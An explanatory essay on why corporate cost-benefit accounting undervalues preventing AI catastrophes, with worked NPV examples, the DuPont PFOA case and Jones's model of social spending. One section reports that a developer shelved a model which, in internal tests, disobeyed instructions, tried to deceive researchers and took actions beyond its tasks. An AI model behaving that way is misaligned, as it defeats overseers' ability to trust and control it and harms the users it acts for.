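# Why company cost-benefit accounting undervalues the prevention of AI catastrophes

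## How a company decides whether safety spending pays

Cost-benefit accounting means estimating in money what a decision will cost and what it will bring, and comparing the two. Companies use it to choose among projects and governments use it to choose among policies. They can reach opposite answers about the same project, because they count different people's gains and losses. For most purchases the difference is small. It becomes very large for spending that prevents a catastrophic harm: a rare event causing mass death or losses of billions of dollars, mostly to people who are neither owners nor customers of the company. (Lawmakers draw the line in their own ways, and California's SB 53, a statute on the most advanced artificial intelligence, sets numerical thresholds.)

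Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived discussion of this old problem because some economists and many AI researchers think the technology could cause such an event. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, gives two examples: someone might use AI to design a virus far deadlier than smallpox, or people might lose power over a machine much more intelligent than they are. Mitigation is spending or delay that lowers the probability or size of a catastrophic harm. A developer might, for example, test a model for longer before release or guard it better against theft. How much mitigation the developer undertakes depends partly on how its finance department calculates the costs and benefits.

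### Net present value

A company that appraises a project first forecasts its cash flows, the money that will leave and enter the business in each year of the project's life. It then discounts them. A dollar due next year is worth less than a dollar in hand, because the company could put today's dollar to work in the meantime. A firm that expects to earn 15% a year therefore values $100 due in twelve months at about $87 today, and $100 due in ten years at about $25. Adding up the discounted gains and subtracting the cost gives the net present value:

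NPV = B₁/(1 + r) + B₂/(1 + r)² + … + Bₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ − C

C is the upfront cost, B₁ to Bₙ are the net gains in each year, and r is the discount rate. If the result is above zero, the project earns more than the firm could earn elsewhere at rate r, and the textbook advice is to go ahead.

An analyst can also find the discount rate r at which the net present value is zero, which is called the project's internal rate of return. The company compares this with its hurdle rate, the minimum yearly return it demands before it approves a project. Companies often base the hurdle rate on the cost of capital, the return that investors require for funding a company given its risk, though a firm may demand more. For an ordinary project, with one outlay followed by a run of gains, the internal rate of return and net present value tests agree. Some managers also look at the payback period, the time a project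 takes to return its initial outlay, which ignores everything after that point.

### Safety spending in the same form

A safety measure usually earns no revenue. Its benefit is a loss that does not happen, which analysts usually value in a forecast by using the expected loss, the size of the loss multiplied by the chance that it occurs in a given year. ENISA's *Introduction to Return on Security Investment* (2012), a guide from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, illustrates the standard calculation with an imaginary firm that suffers five virus attacks a year at €15,000 each, an expected loss of €75,000. Anti-virus software costing €25,000 a year would block 80% of the attacks, saving €60,000. The net saving of €35,000 is 140% of the cost, so the software is worth buying.

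That ratio doesn't account for time, so a project can pass it and still fail the company's usual test. *Measuring Return on Risk Reduction* (Stogner and Voicu, 2026), an industry guide to cybersecurity budgets, gives an example. A consulting firm expects to lose $500,000 a year to ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until someone pays. An email filter would cut that loss by 80%, or $400,000 a year, and would cost $700,000 up front plus $100,000 a year for three years. The firm would save $1.2 million for $1 million, a simple return of 20%. But the net saving of $300,000 a year, discounted at 15%, is worth only about $685,000, which is $15,000 less than the upfront cost. The filter's internal rate of return is 13.7%, so it fails the firm's 15% hurdle. For a bank that expects to lose $850,000 a year, a similar filter at the same price has an internal rate of return of 44.6%, even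 though it stops a smaller share of the losses.

The hurdle exists because the firm could spend the money for the filter on something else. If a security project returns 8% and new product features return 20%, Stogner and Voicu consider the features the obvious choice. They also let a firm add a premium to its discount rate when it is unsure how much loss a measure will prevent, so that it values a dollar of expected loss avoided less than a dollar of cash.

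The same bookkeeping has now reached AI. Huwyler (2025), in *The Risk-Adjusted Intelligence Dividend*, offers a framework for companies that are deciding whether to adopt an AI system:

Risk-adjusted ROI = gross benefits + risk-reduction benefits − risk-increase costs − total cost of ownership

ROI stands for return on investment, but here it is a sum of money rather than a ratio. Gross benefits are the labour saved and the extra revenue, and the total cost of ownership includes computing, retraining and legal compliance. The two middle terms come from what Huwyler calls the risk delta. For each possible failure, the analyst multiplies the loss from one occurrence by the yearly rate, once for the existing process and once for the process with AI, and takes the difference. The sum of these differences shows, in dollars a year, how much safer or less safe the system makes the company.

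Many companies leave risk out of their business cases altogether. A project that cuts fraud or accidents then looks worse than it is, because the company hasn't counted the avoided loss as income. Huwyler designed this framework to correct that, and a safety team would do better under it than under none. But the framework needs a probability for every scenario, and Huwyler concedes that these are hard to produce for threats without precedent.

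Security economists add a ceiling on spending. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions about how money reduces the chance of a breach, the best amount to spend never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply the rule to AI agents, programs that take actions on a user's behalf, and advise organisations to spend less than about a third of the expected harm on controls. Stogner and Voicu note that the rule assumes risk falls smoothly as spending rises, whereas real security purchases come in lumps, and ENISA cites a later study that doubted whether any fixed percentage holds. Which losses the company counts matters more here. If the expected loss covers only the company's own damage, the ceiling can be far below what would be worth spending to protect everyone.

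### Whose losses go into the sum

All of these calculations count only the company's own losses. Huwyler lists the costs of an incident as direct costs, remediation, regulatory penalties and damage to reputation. In one of Huwyler's examples, a lender lets an algorithm decide on loans. An applicant whom a biased algorithm rejects may lose the chance to buy a house, but the lender's analyst leaves out that loss and enters a lawsuit or fine if one seems likely. The security writer Bruce Schneier uses the same convention in a passage that ENISA reprints. He imagines being in charge of preventing terrorism at a chlorine plant and asks what a large and very deadly explosion would cost the company in money and reputation. He wanted to show how much the answer depends on guesswork, but even an accurate figure would leave out most of what the neighbours lost.

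An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a decision and so is missing from the decider's accounts. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) mathematically models companies that deploy AI under the threat of security breaches. If p is the chance of a breach and L is the company's loss from it, the company's expected loss is p × L. Society's is (1 + e) × p × L, where e is the damage to outsiders as a multiple of the company's own loss. In the model, a company that considers only its own loss deploys at least as much AI as would be best for society, and may deploy more. A break-in that mostly hurts the company has a small e. In a catastrophe, most of the damage by definition falls outside the company, so e is above 1 and may be far above it.

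*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI developers, arguing that they keep the gains from building more powerful models but leave the cost of catastrophic risk out of their decisions about release and scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that firms have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source, and that a firm that spends heavily on mitigation may lose ground to faster rivals. These arguments rest on economic theory, not on measurements of what developers spend, but they match the way people write business cases. The business case template from Darapaneni and colleagues has a row for externalities, but the benefit it lists there is reduced liability, so preventing harm to outsiders earns the company little or nothing until the law assigns that harm to someone.

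A social appraisal applies the same arithmetic to everyone's losses, and governments have written rules for it. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), the manual for appraising public spending and regulation, requires officials to count significant costs, benefits and risks for households, businesses and charities as well as for their own organisation. Officials put a money value on effects such as health where they can, discount the results, and subtract costs from benefits to get a net present social value. The manual defines social value as value to UK residents, so an appraisal of this kind understates the cost of a disaster that spreads across borders.

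### An invented mitigation

The table illustrates the difference with an invented company and mitigation. Its numbers are also invented, chosen for easy arithmetic, and are not estimates of the real risk from AI.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Cost of the mitigation, at the start | $400 million |
| Size of the catastrophic harm, to everyone | $200 billion |
| Yearly chance of the harm without the mitigation | 0.4% |
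| Yearly chance with it | 0.2% |
| Years for which it works | 10 |
| Return probability | 40% |
| Owners' stake | $40 billion |
| Hurdle rate | 15% |
| Manager's horizon | four years |

US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, so $200 billion corresponds to about 20,000 deaths with no other damage. The last four rows concern only the company, and a social appraisal excludes them.

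Without the mitigation, the expected loss to everyone is 0.4% of $200 billion, or $800 million a year. The mitigation cuts that to $400 million, saving an expected $400 million a year for ten years. At a discount rate of 3%, the first year's saving is worth $388 million today, the tenth year's is worth $298 million, and all ten total about $3.41 billion. Subtracting the mitigation's $400 million cost leaves a net present social value of about $3.01 billion. This assumes the harm could happen more than once. If it could happen only once, the ten savings would be worth about $3.33 billion instead of $3.41 billion.

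The 3% comes from public practice. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent study for the UK Treasury, recommends that rate, after inflation, for public projects lasting up to thirty years, down from 3.5%. The Treasury then announced that it would make the cut, according to the news outlet WDEZ. For projects that protect society from severe systemic shocks, such as pandemic preparations, Freeman and Groom would lower the rate to 1.5%. They reason that a dollar does the most good when a disaster has made everyone poorer, so a project that delivers its benefits then deserves a lower rate. The premium that Stogner and Voicu allow on loss reduction instead raises a company's rate.

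A measure against AI catastrophes arguably belongs in that protected class, and at 1.5% the savings would be worth $3.69 billion. American officials might use a higher rate. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records that the White House budget office withdrew its 2023 guidance on regulatory analysis in February 2025 and went back to the 2003 version. That version has agencies use both 3% and 7%. Even at 7%, the savings are worth $2.81 billion, seven times the cost.

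The assumed effect on the odds matters more than the discount rate. Officials who follow the Green Book calculate a switching value, the point at which a changed assumption would stop a project from being worthwhile. At a 3% discount rate, the mitigation breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of the harm by about 0.023 percentage points instead of the assumed 0.2, so it could be less than an eighth as effective as its designers believe and still be worth buying.

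The mitigation's value appears only in the average return, because it comes from preventing an unlikely harm, and some common ways of presenting results would hide it. Huwyler advises companies to show a project's return at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles instead of as a single number, which is sensible for a system that saves labour. But this mitigation lowers the chance that the harm occurs within the decade from about 3.9% to about 2.0%, so in about 98 cases out of 100 the spending makes no difference to whether it occurs. All three percentiles would show a loss of $400 million.

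Serious social appraisals of AI risk have also favoured spending large sums. Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts from the same $10 million value of a life. At that value, an average American would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's economic output per person. How much to spend then depends on how much spending reduces the risk. In a rough calculation, Jones multiplies three numbers: how strongly the risk responds to spending (0.01, meaning that 1% more spending lowers the risk by a hundredth of 1%), the size of the risk (1%), and the value of a person's remaining life (180 times a year's consumption). The product suggests spending about 1.8% of national output.

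The full model supports spending at least 1% a year in most scenarios, and the average over many random draws of the assumptions is above 8%. Spending does not pay where the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. The weak point of any such estimate is that the effectiveness of the spending is assumed, and Jones tries a wide range of values for it.

Jones gets these results without placing any value on future generations. He describes the calculation as selfish, but it covers a whole population in which each person pays to protect their own life. In *Essays on Longtermism*, Shulman and Thornley likewise find that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. A government can act on this calculation because the people it protects also pay its taxes, whereas a company would be spending its owners' money to protect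 the public.

### Where the company's answer departs

At its 15% hurdle rate, the hypothetical company will approve the $400 million mitigation only if it expects the measure to prevent about $80 million a year in losses on its own accounts for ten years. That is a fifth of what the measure saves everyone. The company's analysts can apply the method correctly, find a smaller saving, and reject the project even though approving it would be better for society.

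The analysts' calculation differs from a social cost-benefit analysis in five ways. First, they count a harm only if it comes back to the company through courts, regulators or lost business, and the chance of that, the return probability, is 40%. Second, they must estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, and they may set it too low or leave the event out. Third, limited liability means shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so the analysts cap the loss at the owners' stake of $40 billion, although the harm is five times as large. Fourth, they use the hurdle rate instead of the social discount rate, so a dollar saved in the tenth year counts for 25 cents instead of 74. Fifth, the manager who signs the decision may look only four years ahead, which would leave out the last six years of savings.

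## Which harms and costs enter the company's books

A harm enters a company's accounts when somebody can make the company pay for it. Customers can do this without going to court, by leaving or demanding a lower price. People who never dealt with the company have to rely on judges, regulators or public anger. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, distinguishes product accidents, which injure buyers, from non-product accidents, which injure strangers. Trout finds that market forces reinforce the law mainly for product accidents and small risks. A catastrophic harm falls mostly on strangers, so how much of it enters the accounts depends heavily on how often strangers can make the company pay.

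### Harm to customers

Suppose a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency loses goodwill and may owe a penalty, so it would pay more for a model that makes fewer such mistakes. The developer can therefore charge more for a safer model, even if nobody blames it for the error. In this way, the developer's revenue reflects part of the customer's loss.

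Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, a mathematical model from October 2026, works out when this incentive is strong. One developer sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies. The developer chooses how much safety training to do. Each firm then bargains over its access fee, decides whether to add safety training of its own, and competes for customers. A firm's cost of producing one unit is:

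c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the penalty for safety mistakes, n is the developer's safety data, and k is the firm's own safety data. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the developer's data suit the firm's tasks less well than the firm's own data do. The exponent β sets how fast accidents fall as training increases.

In this market, competition generally makes firms do more safety training than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and wins sales from its rivals, which it counts as a gain even though the industry gains nothing when a customer switches from one firm to another. Tsoy's formulas imply that a cut in one firm's costs is worth (2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ) times as much to that firm as to the industry, where m is the number of firms and γ measures how similar their products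 are, from 0 to 1. With five firms and γ at 0.5, the ratio is about 2.3.

More competition can sometimes reduce safety training, because each additional firm shrinks the others' profits and therefore the reward for investing. The developer may also invest too little, because its training benefits every firm that uses the model but bargaining over fees gives it only part of that value. The firms might together be willing to pay for more training, but they negotiate separately.

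Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and models only lower-impact errors, whose frequency falls predictably as training data grow. In Tsoy's model, accidents increase in step with use, so a firm pays for them every year and can see what an improvement is worth. A catastrophe does not create these yearly costs, and most of its victims are not the firm's customers. Even for ordinary accidents, market pressure can be weak because buyers often know less than sellers about a product's risks. Tsoy's result is therefore reassuring about the mitigation of errors such as chatbots misleading travellers, but not of catastrophic risks such as a model helping someone make a virus.

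### Harm to strangers: DuPont and C8

In 1984, the chemical company DuPont faced a choice about harm to strangers. Lawsuits later made thousands of its internal documents public, and Shapira and Zingales (2026) used them in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* to reconstruct the costs and benefits as the company's executives would have seen them.

From 1951 to 2013, DuPont used a chemical called PFOA, or C8, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. The company poured PFOA into the Ohio River, buried it in landfills that leaked into wells, and released it from smokestacks. By 2003, the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of it.

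By the early 1960s DuPont's scientists knew that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits, and in 1979 an internal laboratory reported that it killed dogs. By the end of the 1970s they also knew that it doesn't break down and that it builds up in the body. In 1981 the supplier, 3M, told DuPont of a study in which exposed rats had pups with eye and nostril defects. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven women who had worked with PFOA while pregnant, and two of the babies had eye and nostril defects. The company moved its female workers out of the unit but did not tell the authorities or the people living nearby. In 1984 employees quietly collected tap water from the surrounding area, and tests found PFOA in it.

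The heads of nine business units met that May to consider whether DuPont should stop using PFOA, keep using it and install equipment to reduce emissions, or keep using it without the equipment. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop, but they worried that stopping would endanger a very profitable business. They chose to continue without the equipment, and DuPont then more than doubled production.

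The table gives Shapira and Zingales's estimates of what was at stake, all in 1984 dollars.

| Item | Present value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| Profit from making Teflon with PFOA | about $1.1 billion |
| Cost of an incinerator to cut the emissions | $18.8 million |
| Harm to the health of 70,000 people nearby | $369 million |
| Penalties DuPont went on to pay | about $100 million |

The incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. The estimate of harm is deliberately low, since it covers only six diseases in the six closest water districts and leaves out environmental damage and the lower quality of life of people who fell ill. Even so, it is about twenty times the cost of the incinerator. Building the incinerator was clearly the best option for society, because DuPont could have kept the profit and, to the extent that the incinerator worked, avoided the harm.

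The shareholders' best option depended on the penalties. The large ones began in 2005, when DuPont settled a class action over drinking water for $107 million and agreed to pay for a health study and medical monitoring worth about $350 million. It also paid the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) $16.5 million for failing to report what it knew. In 2017 it settled 3,500 individual lawsuits for $670 million. The total is more than $1.1 billion, but Shapira and Zingales discount each payment at 9.8% a year, the interest rate on short-term government debt in 1984. At that rate, the $670 million was worth about $31 million when the executives met.

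The incinerator was worth buying for shareholders only if the chance that the company would have to pay, multiplied by $100 million, exceeded $18.8 million, which required a chance above about 19%. Shapira and Zingales doubt that anyone at DuPont put the chance that high. The law relied on companies to report the dangers of their own chemicals, and many did not. In 1991 the EPA offered reduced penalties for late reports, and companies sent in 11,000, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined.

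The case against DuPont succeeded only through a series of unlikely events. Robert Bilott, a corporate defence lawyer, represented a farming family whose cattle had died. Managers and lawyers had written candid emails without realising that a court could obtain them. West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. Bilott's team then used settlement money to pay about 65,000 neighbours $400 each for a blood test and an interview, and the data let an independent panel link the chemical to six diseases. If four independent events each had an even chance, all four would happen about 6% of the time.

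DuPont's managers also influenced the probability that the company would be held liable. In 1991, company scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure, but executives eventually refused, deciding to "do the study after we are sued". Shapira and Zingales therefore think heavier penalties alone might backfire by giving companies even more reason to hide what they know.

The calculation does not prove that the executives reasoned this way. The documents show real uncertainty about how much harm PFOA would do, and the memo on the 1984 meeting left out important findings and recorded a consensus that low exposure was safe. Nobody knows what probability the executives had in mind. The 19% threshold also applies only if they foresaw the penalties exactly. If they had expected penalties three times as large, it would have been about 6%. Shapira and Zingales also studied only one company,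 which they chose because its good reputation made misconduct seem unlikely. The case shows that polluting could make money for shareholders even when the company was eventually caught, but not how often that happens.

DuPont set strict exposure limits for employees and moved women away from the chemical, but the 1984 memo does not discuss acceptable exposure for the community. Shapira and Zingales conclude that the threat to a company's reputation works when harm is immediate, concentrated and certain. An AI catastrophe might be much more visible than slow poisoning, which would raise the chance that the company responsible is held to account. But it could still be hard to trace to one developer, and that developer might hold most of the evidence.

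### What mitigation costs the developer

The company bears the cost of mitigation, by contrast, whether or not anyone sues. Suppose a new model would earn $100 million a week until a rival's better model replaces it. A four-week delay then costs the developer $400 million, which its finance department can forecast from the company's sales.

Safety work also takes up computing capacity that has other profitable uses. Gan's economic model, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (November 2026), starts with a developer using 50% of its chips for research that makes models more capable, 5% for research that makes them safer, and 45% for serving customers. Using more chips for safety means either serving customers less now or delaying better models. Halving the share for capability research slows progress only to about 71% of its previous pace, but customers still wait longer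 for every later improvement. Developers face this trade-off in practice. Anthropic's securities filing, which Gan quotes, describes its chips as a single pool that it moves between uses.

Gan's scenario assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if the developer goes at full speed. Safety research that costs customers about two months' worth of services lowers that chance to 51%. Both figures depend on the assumed 75%, so neither is a forecast. A developer deciding alone would record the lost sales in full, but most of the benefit of the 24-point drop would go to people who pay it nothing.

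Competition makes delay more expensive for the company than for society. If customers move to a competitor during the four weeks, the developer books the lost profit as a loss, although part of it has simply gone to the competitor. If every developer waited, none would lose customers to the others, but no developer can count on that. Trout describes competition for market share as existential for the companies, which pushes research spending away from safety. Gan accounts for the same pressure by capping any delay at twelve months, to represent the possibility that a competitor could overtake the developer.

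A developer that discovers a better way to test models pays the whole cost, most of it up front, but captures only part of the benefit, because rivals can copy the method once it is public. If four equally risky developers would each benefit from the method, the discoverer can count at most a quarter of the reduction in risk as its own, and only to the extent that it would have borne the losses avoided. Keeping the method secret would protect any commercial advantage but leave the other three as dangerous as before. For these reasons, Trout expects the industry to do too little safety research. The problem is smaller for research that also improves the product, and Gan notes that genuine safety research can do this. For example, customers will pay for a model trained to follow instructions.

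Developers also share a reputation. In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania partly melted down, which damaged public trust in nuclear power generally. Trout expects an equivalent AI accident to hurt every developer, including the careful ones. If it cut the combined value of five equal companies by $100 billion, the one responsible would lose $20 billion, and its analysts would not count the $80 billion its competitors lost. Careful companies cannot protect themselves from this loss by being careful. They have a reason to agree on common rules, since each would gain if the others behaved better, but any one of them would gain more by letting the rest bear the cost.

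### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers sometimes accept these costs. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that the company had planned an October launch, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. The model was supposed to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. In internal tests it disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its tasks.

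OpenAI gave up a launch in a fast-moving market and said publicly that safety was the reason, which is evidence against the view that a developer will always release whatever it can sell. The evidence is limited, though, because OpenAI still had new products to sell. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz recorded the release of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The faults would also have hurt paying customers, who don't want software that deceives them or opens applications without permission. A company that cared only about its own profits might have made the same choice. A stronger test would be whether a developer withheld a model that customers liked and that endangered only third parties.

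### What society would pay

By the DuPont estimate, the harm was about twenty times the cost of preventing it. No comparable record exists for AI, so the harm to society has to be estimated with a model such as Jones's. The approach comes from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output to limit a disease that killed about 0.3% of them. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large.

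Jones's model has a single representative person who divides income between consumption and mitigation. Mitigation spending lowers the risk of extinction, but with diminishing effect. The risk without mitigation, δ, is 1% over ten years, and spending could eliminate at most half of it (φ = 0.5). Spending a whole year's output would eliminate half of that removable risk (ξ = 0.5). The value of the life remaining after ten years, V, is about 120 times a year's output per person.

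The most that people would pay to remove the whole removable risk is φ × δ × V, which is 0.5 × 1% × 120, or 60% of a year's output. Jones then derives a rule for whether to spend anything at all:

Spend if ξ × T × φ × δ × V > 1

T is the length of the period in years. With these numbers the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. The full solution is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk were 0.5%, the best share would be 8.3%. If people also valued one future generation as large as the present one, it would be 29.5%.

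Under the rule, it is best to spend nothing when the left side is below 1, as it would be if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending were one-fifth as effective. When Jones drew the assumptions at random, with a risk between zero and 2%, spending nothing was best in a third of the ten million draws. In the United States, where output is about $85,000 a person, 1% of output is about $290 billion a year.

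In *Existential AI risk*, a published reply, Chevalier (2025) accepts that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk but questions the value of life that Jones used. That value comes from measures such as car safety, which mostly protect the people who pay for them, whereas any nation that prevented extinction would protect other nations too. Chevalier instead uses US spending on defence against asteroids. A programme costing about $3 billion may have reduced the ten-year chance of an asteroid destroying the American population by about 12 in a million. Across 340 million people, that is about 4,100 expected lives saved at roughly $0.75 million each, compared with Jones's figure of $7.5 million.

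If the value of life is cut to a tenth, the left side of Jones's rule falls from 3 to 0.3, and the recommended spending in the baseline case is zero. But the asteroid figure measures what a government chose to spend, and governments can spend too little. In a 2023 survey, only 9% of Americans thought that NASA should stay out of asteroid defence. Chevalier suggests that the public may struggle to judge tiny probabilities and that each country may rely on others to pay. Using $0.75 million as the true value of a life would build that underspending into the calculation, so it seems better to read Chevalier's comparison as a warning about political will than as a reason to lower the value of life.

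Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, contrasts AI with Covid in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*. Covid deaths were observable and the cost of preventing them was reasonably clear, while the threat from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what investing against it means. Lashkari also compares AI with climate change, a better-understood danger on which the US spends about 0.6% to 1.2% of output, and asks whether private decisions about AI are inefficient and what the spillovers are. Jones's model cannot be used to answer these questions, because it has only one person, who pays for all mitigation and receives all the benefit. Jones nevertheless thinks AI developers' actions clearly have huge effects on others, and asks whether a tax on AI chips should pay for safety research. Jones's estimate indicates roughly how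 much society should spend on mitigation, but does not measure how far short of that developers fall.

### Benefits that developers do not capture

A company's accounts leave out benefits to others as well as harms to them. When a new model saves a patient's life or makes a small business more productive, the developer receives its subscription fee and the users keep the rest of the value. If developers earn only a small part of the value they create, they may build and release AI more slowly than is best for society, in which case extra caution would make matters worse.

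When prevention delays an AI model, users also lose the benefits they would have had from it, and these can be large. Jones concluded in earlier work that if AI lowers death rates, relatively large one-time risks of killing everyone could be worth taking in return. Users' losses could even reverse the result for the hypothetical mitigation if its $400 million cost were entirely profit lost through delay. A developer that kept 10% of the value of its models would lose $400 million while its users lost another $3.6 billion. The delay would then cost society $4 billion, more than the $3.41 billion the mitigation saves at a 3% discount rate. The mitigation would be worth its cost to society only if the developer kept more than about 12% of the value.

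That calculation probably overstates the cost of a delay. During the four weeks, customers can use the developer's older model or a competitor's newest one, so they lose only the difference in quality. Some of the developer's lost profit goes to competitors. If the whole industry paused, the users' loss would be much closer to the full amount, so the argument applies more strongly to a general slowdown than to one company's decision to test for longer.

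The objection also depends on whether mitigation has to slow AI down. Better protection against theft, or more people testing a model during development, might delay nothing. A company can be too slow to release useful products and still spend too little on preventing disasters, and one error doesn't offset the other if they can be corrected separately. Lashkari doubts that they can be separated so neatly, since most proposals for reducing catastrophic risk also affect how fast AI develops. A fair appraisal of a mitigation that consists mainly of delay therefore has to include what users lose by waiting, but the benefits a company doesn't capture are no reason to spend less on measures that leave the release date alone.

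### The saving that comes back to the invented company

The invented mitigation costs $400 million and saves everyone an expected $400 million a year for ten years. The company's analysts expect the harm to come back to the company only 40% of the time, so they multiply the saving by 0.4:

0.4 × $400 million = $160 million a year

At a 3% discount rate, ten years of these benefits are worth about $1.36 billion to the company, compared with $3.41 billion to society. Subtracting the $400 million cost leaves the company $960 million, about a third of the net social value.

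The company would still approve the mitigation at this point, because its 15% hurdle rate requires a saving of only about $80 million a year, half of the $160 million that remains. But if the probability that the harm comes back to the company were below 20% instead of 40%, the saving would drop under $80 million and the company would reject the mitigation. DuPont's executives may well have thought their own chance of paying was lower than 20%. The $160 million also assumes that whenever the harm comes back, the company pays for all $200 billion of it, which is five times what its owners could lose.

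## Estimating the odds and size of a disaster without precedent

The invented company's saving of $160 million a year depends on two numbers that nobody has observed, a 0.4% yearly chance of the harm and a loss of $200 billion if it happens. For an ordinary danger, a risk department can look up both. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), a paper on measuring AI risk, gives the example of liver damage from new drugs. Doctors know what liver damage looks like and what it costs, so they mainly need to find out how often a drug causes it, which they can do by counting cases in trials and patient records. No such record exists for the most advanced AI. Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty for events that people can list but cannot assign odds to. A disaster that nobody has thought of is not on the list at all, so a net present value calculation counts its loss as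 zero.

Companies usually start from a list of risks. *A Framework for Risk Management of Extreme Events* (Kunreuther, 2012), a presentation on interviews with large American companies, quotes a vice-president whose firm lists 105. Each business unit picks the 50 that apply to it most, scores them on likelihood, impact, speed and how well the firm can mitigate them, and then assesses the top ten. This kind of scoring can rank a rare catastrophe below routine losses. Suppose a firm rates likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. A shipping delay that happens every year and costs $10 million might score 5 × 2 = 10, while the $200 billion harm scores 1 × 5 = 5. Yet the company's expected share of that harm is $320 million a year, 32 times the cost of the delay.

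### Filling in the two numbers

The simplest estimate of a disaster's yearly chance is its past frequency, which is easy to defend because it uses real events. But a rare disaster can go many years without happening, so its past frequency is often zero even when the risk is real. A company with a 0.4% yearly chance of causing a disaster has a 92% chance of going twenty years without one. It would need about 750 years without a disaster to rule out a chance that high with 95% confidence. Five equally risky developers that pooled their records would still need about 150 years each.

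Estimating the odds from past years also requires the danger to stay the same, and with AI it does not. Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2024 exercise at the research institute RAND, in which teams of researchers played attackers planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to whether their plans were viable. Models have improved greatly since then, so that result is weak evidence about the risk next year. Carpenter and colleagues call the habit of inferring future risks only from past ones the Lucretius problem, after the Roman poet.

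An analyst can instead write a scenario, a chain of events that ends in a loss, such as a thief stealing a model and using it to attack power grids. Scenarios can cover events that have never happened and show where a safeguard might break the chain. But the possible chains are endless, so one chief risk officer whom Kunreuther quotes prefers reverse stress testing, in which a firm starts with a loss that would hurt it badly and asks what could cause it.

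Planners also tend to imagine something close to what they have already seen. Ballesteros and Kunreuther (2018), in *Organizational Decision Making Under Uncertainty Shocks*, drew on interviews at more than 100 S&P 500 companies. After an avian flu outbreak, one retailer prepared for an H5 strain, and its plan did not fit the H1 strain that arrived a couple of years later. A chemical company had its leaders work out what they would do if sales volumes fell by 5%, 10% or 20%, but the financial crisis then hit some of its businesses harder than the worst of these cases. Even a good scenario gives only the size of the loss, and planners must still estimate its probability.

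Experts can estimate the probability of something that has never happened, and they can take account of recent changes in the technology, but their estimates vary widely. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic employee put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%, whereas Jones's baseline was 1% over ten years. The employee's figure has no time period, so an analyst could not use it in a yearly calculation. Experts on unprecedented events also lack the feedback that weather forecasters get, because there are no past disasters to show whose estimates were good.

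The way a company combines expert estimates can decide whether it funds a mitigation. Suppose five experts put the yearly chance of the $200 billion harm at 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.4% and 4%, and the mitigation would halve that chance. Using the median, 0.1%, the company would expect to save $40 million a year, half of what its 15% hurdle rate requires. Using the average, about 0.9%, it would expect to save $365 million, more than four times the requirement. The average is the right figure for an expected loss if every expert deserves equal weight, but here it depends almost entirely on one expert. Without the fifth estimate, the average falls to 0.14% and the company rejects the project.

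Near misses happen more often than disasters, so a company can count them. If a developer has four a year, and one in a thousand such incidents would turn into a catastrophe, the yearly chance is about 0.4%. The count may be reliable, but the one-in-a-thousand rate is another guess. Near misses do teach practical lessons. An energy company told Kunreuther that it mistakenly sent all its repair crews to one area after Hurricane Rita in 2005, and that the mistake helped it prepare for Hurricane Ike in 2008.

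People can underestimate a danger because their protection against it worked. *High Stakes Decision Making* (Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues, 2001), a review of research on rare and costly events, describes a simulation in which players chose how much to spend on protection against earthquakes. When the protection worked, players saw little damage, concluded that earthquakes were not very dangerous, and spent too little. When it failed, they blamed the damage on having spent too little and spent more. A developer whose safeguards stop every attack could likewise underestimate the danger and spend too little on prevention.

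Any one company has few near misses, and it has reasons to keep them private. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from a Washington think tank, proposes a federal database of AI incidents modelled on the system through which aviation workers report safety problems. The database would supply some of the missing data on how often losses happen and how large they are. It would help most with frequent, moderate losses, and analysts would still have to extrapolate from those to a catastrophe.

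### Loss limits

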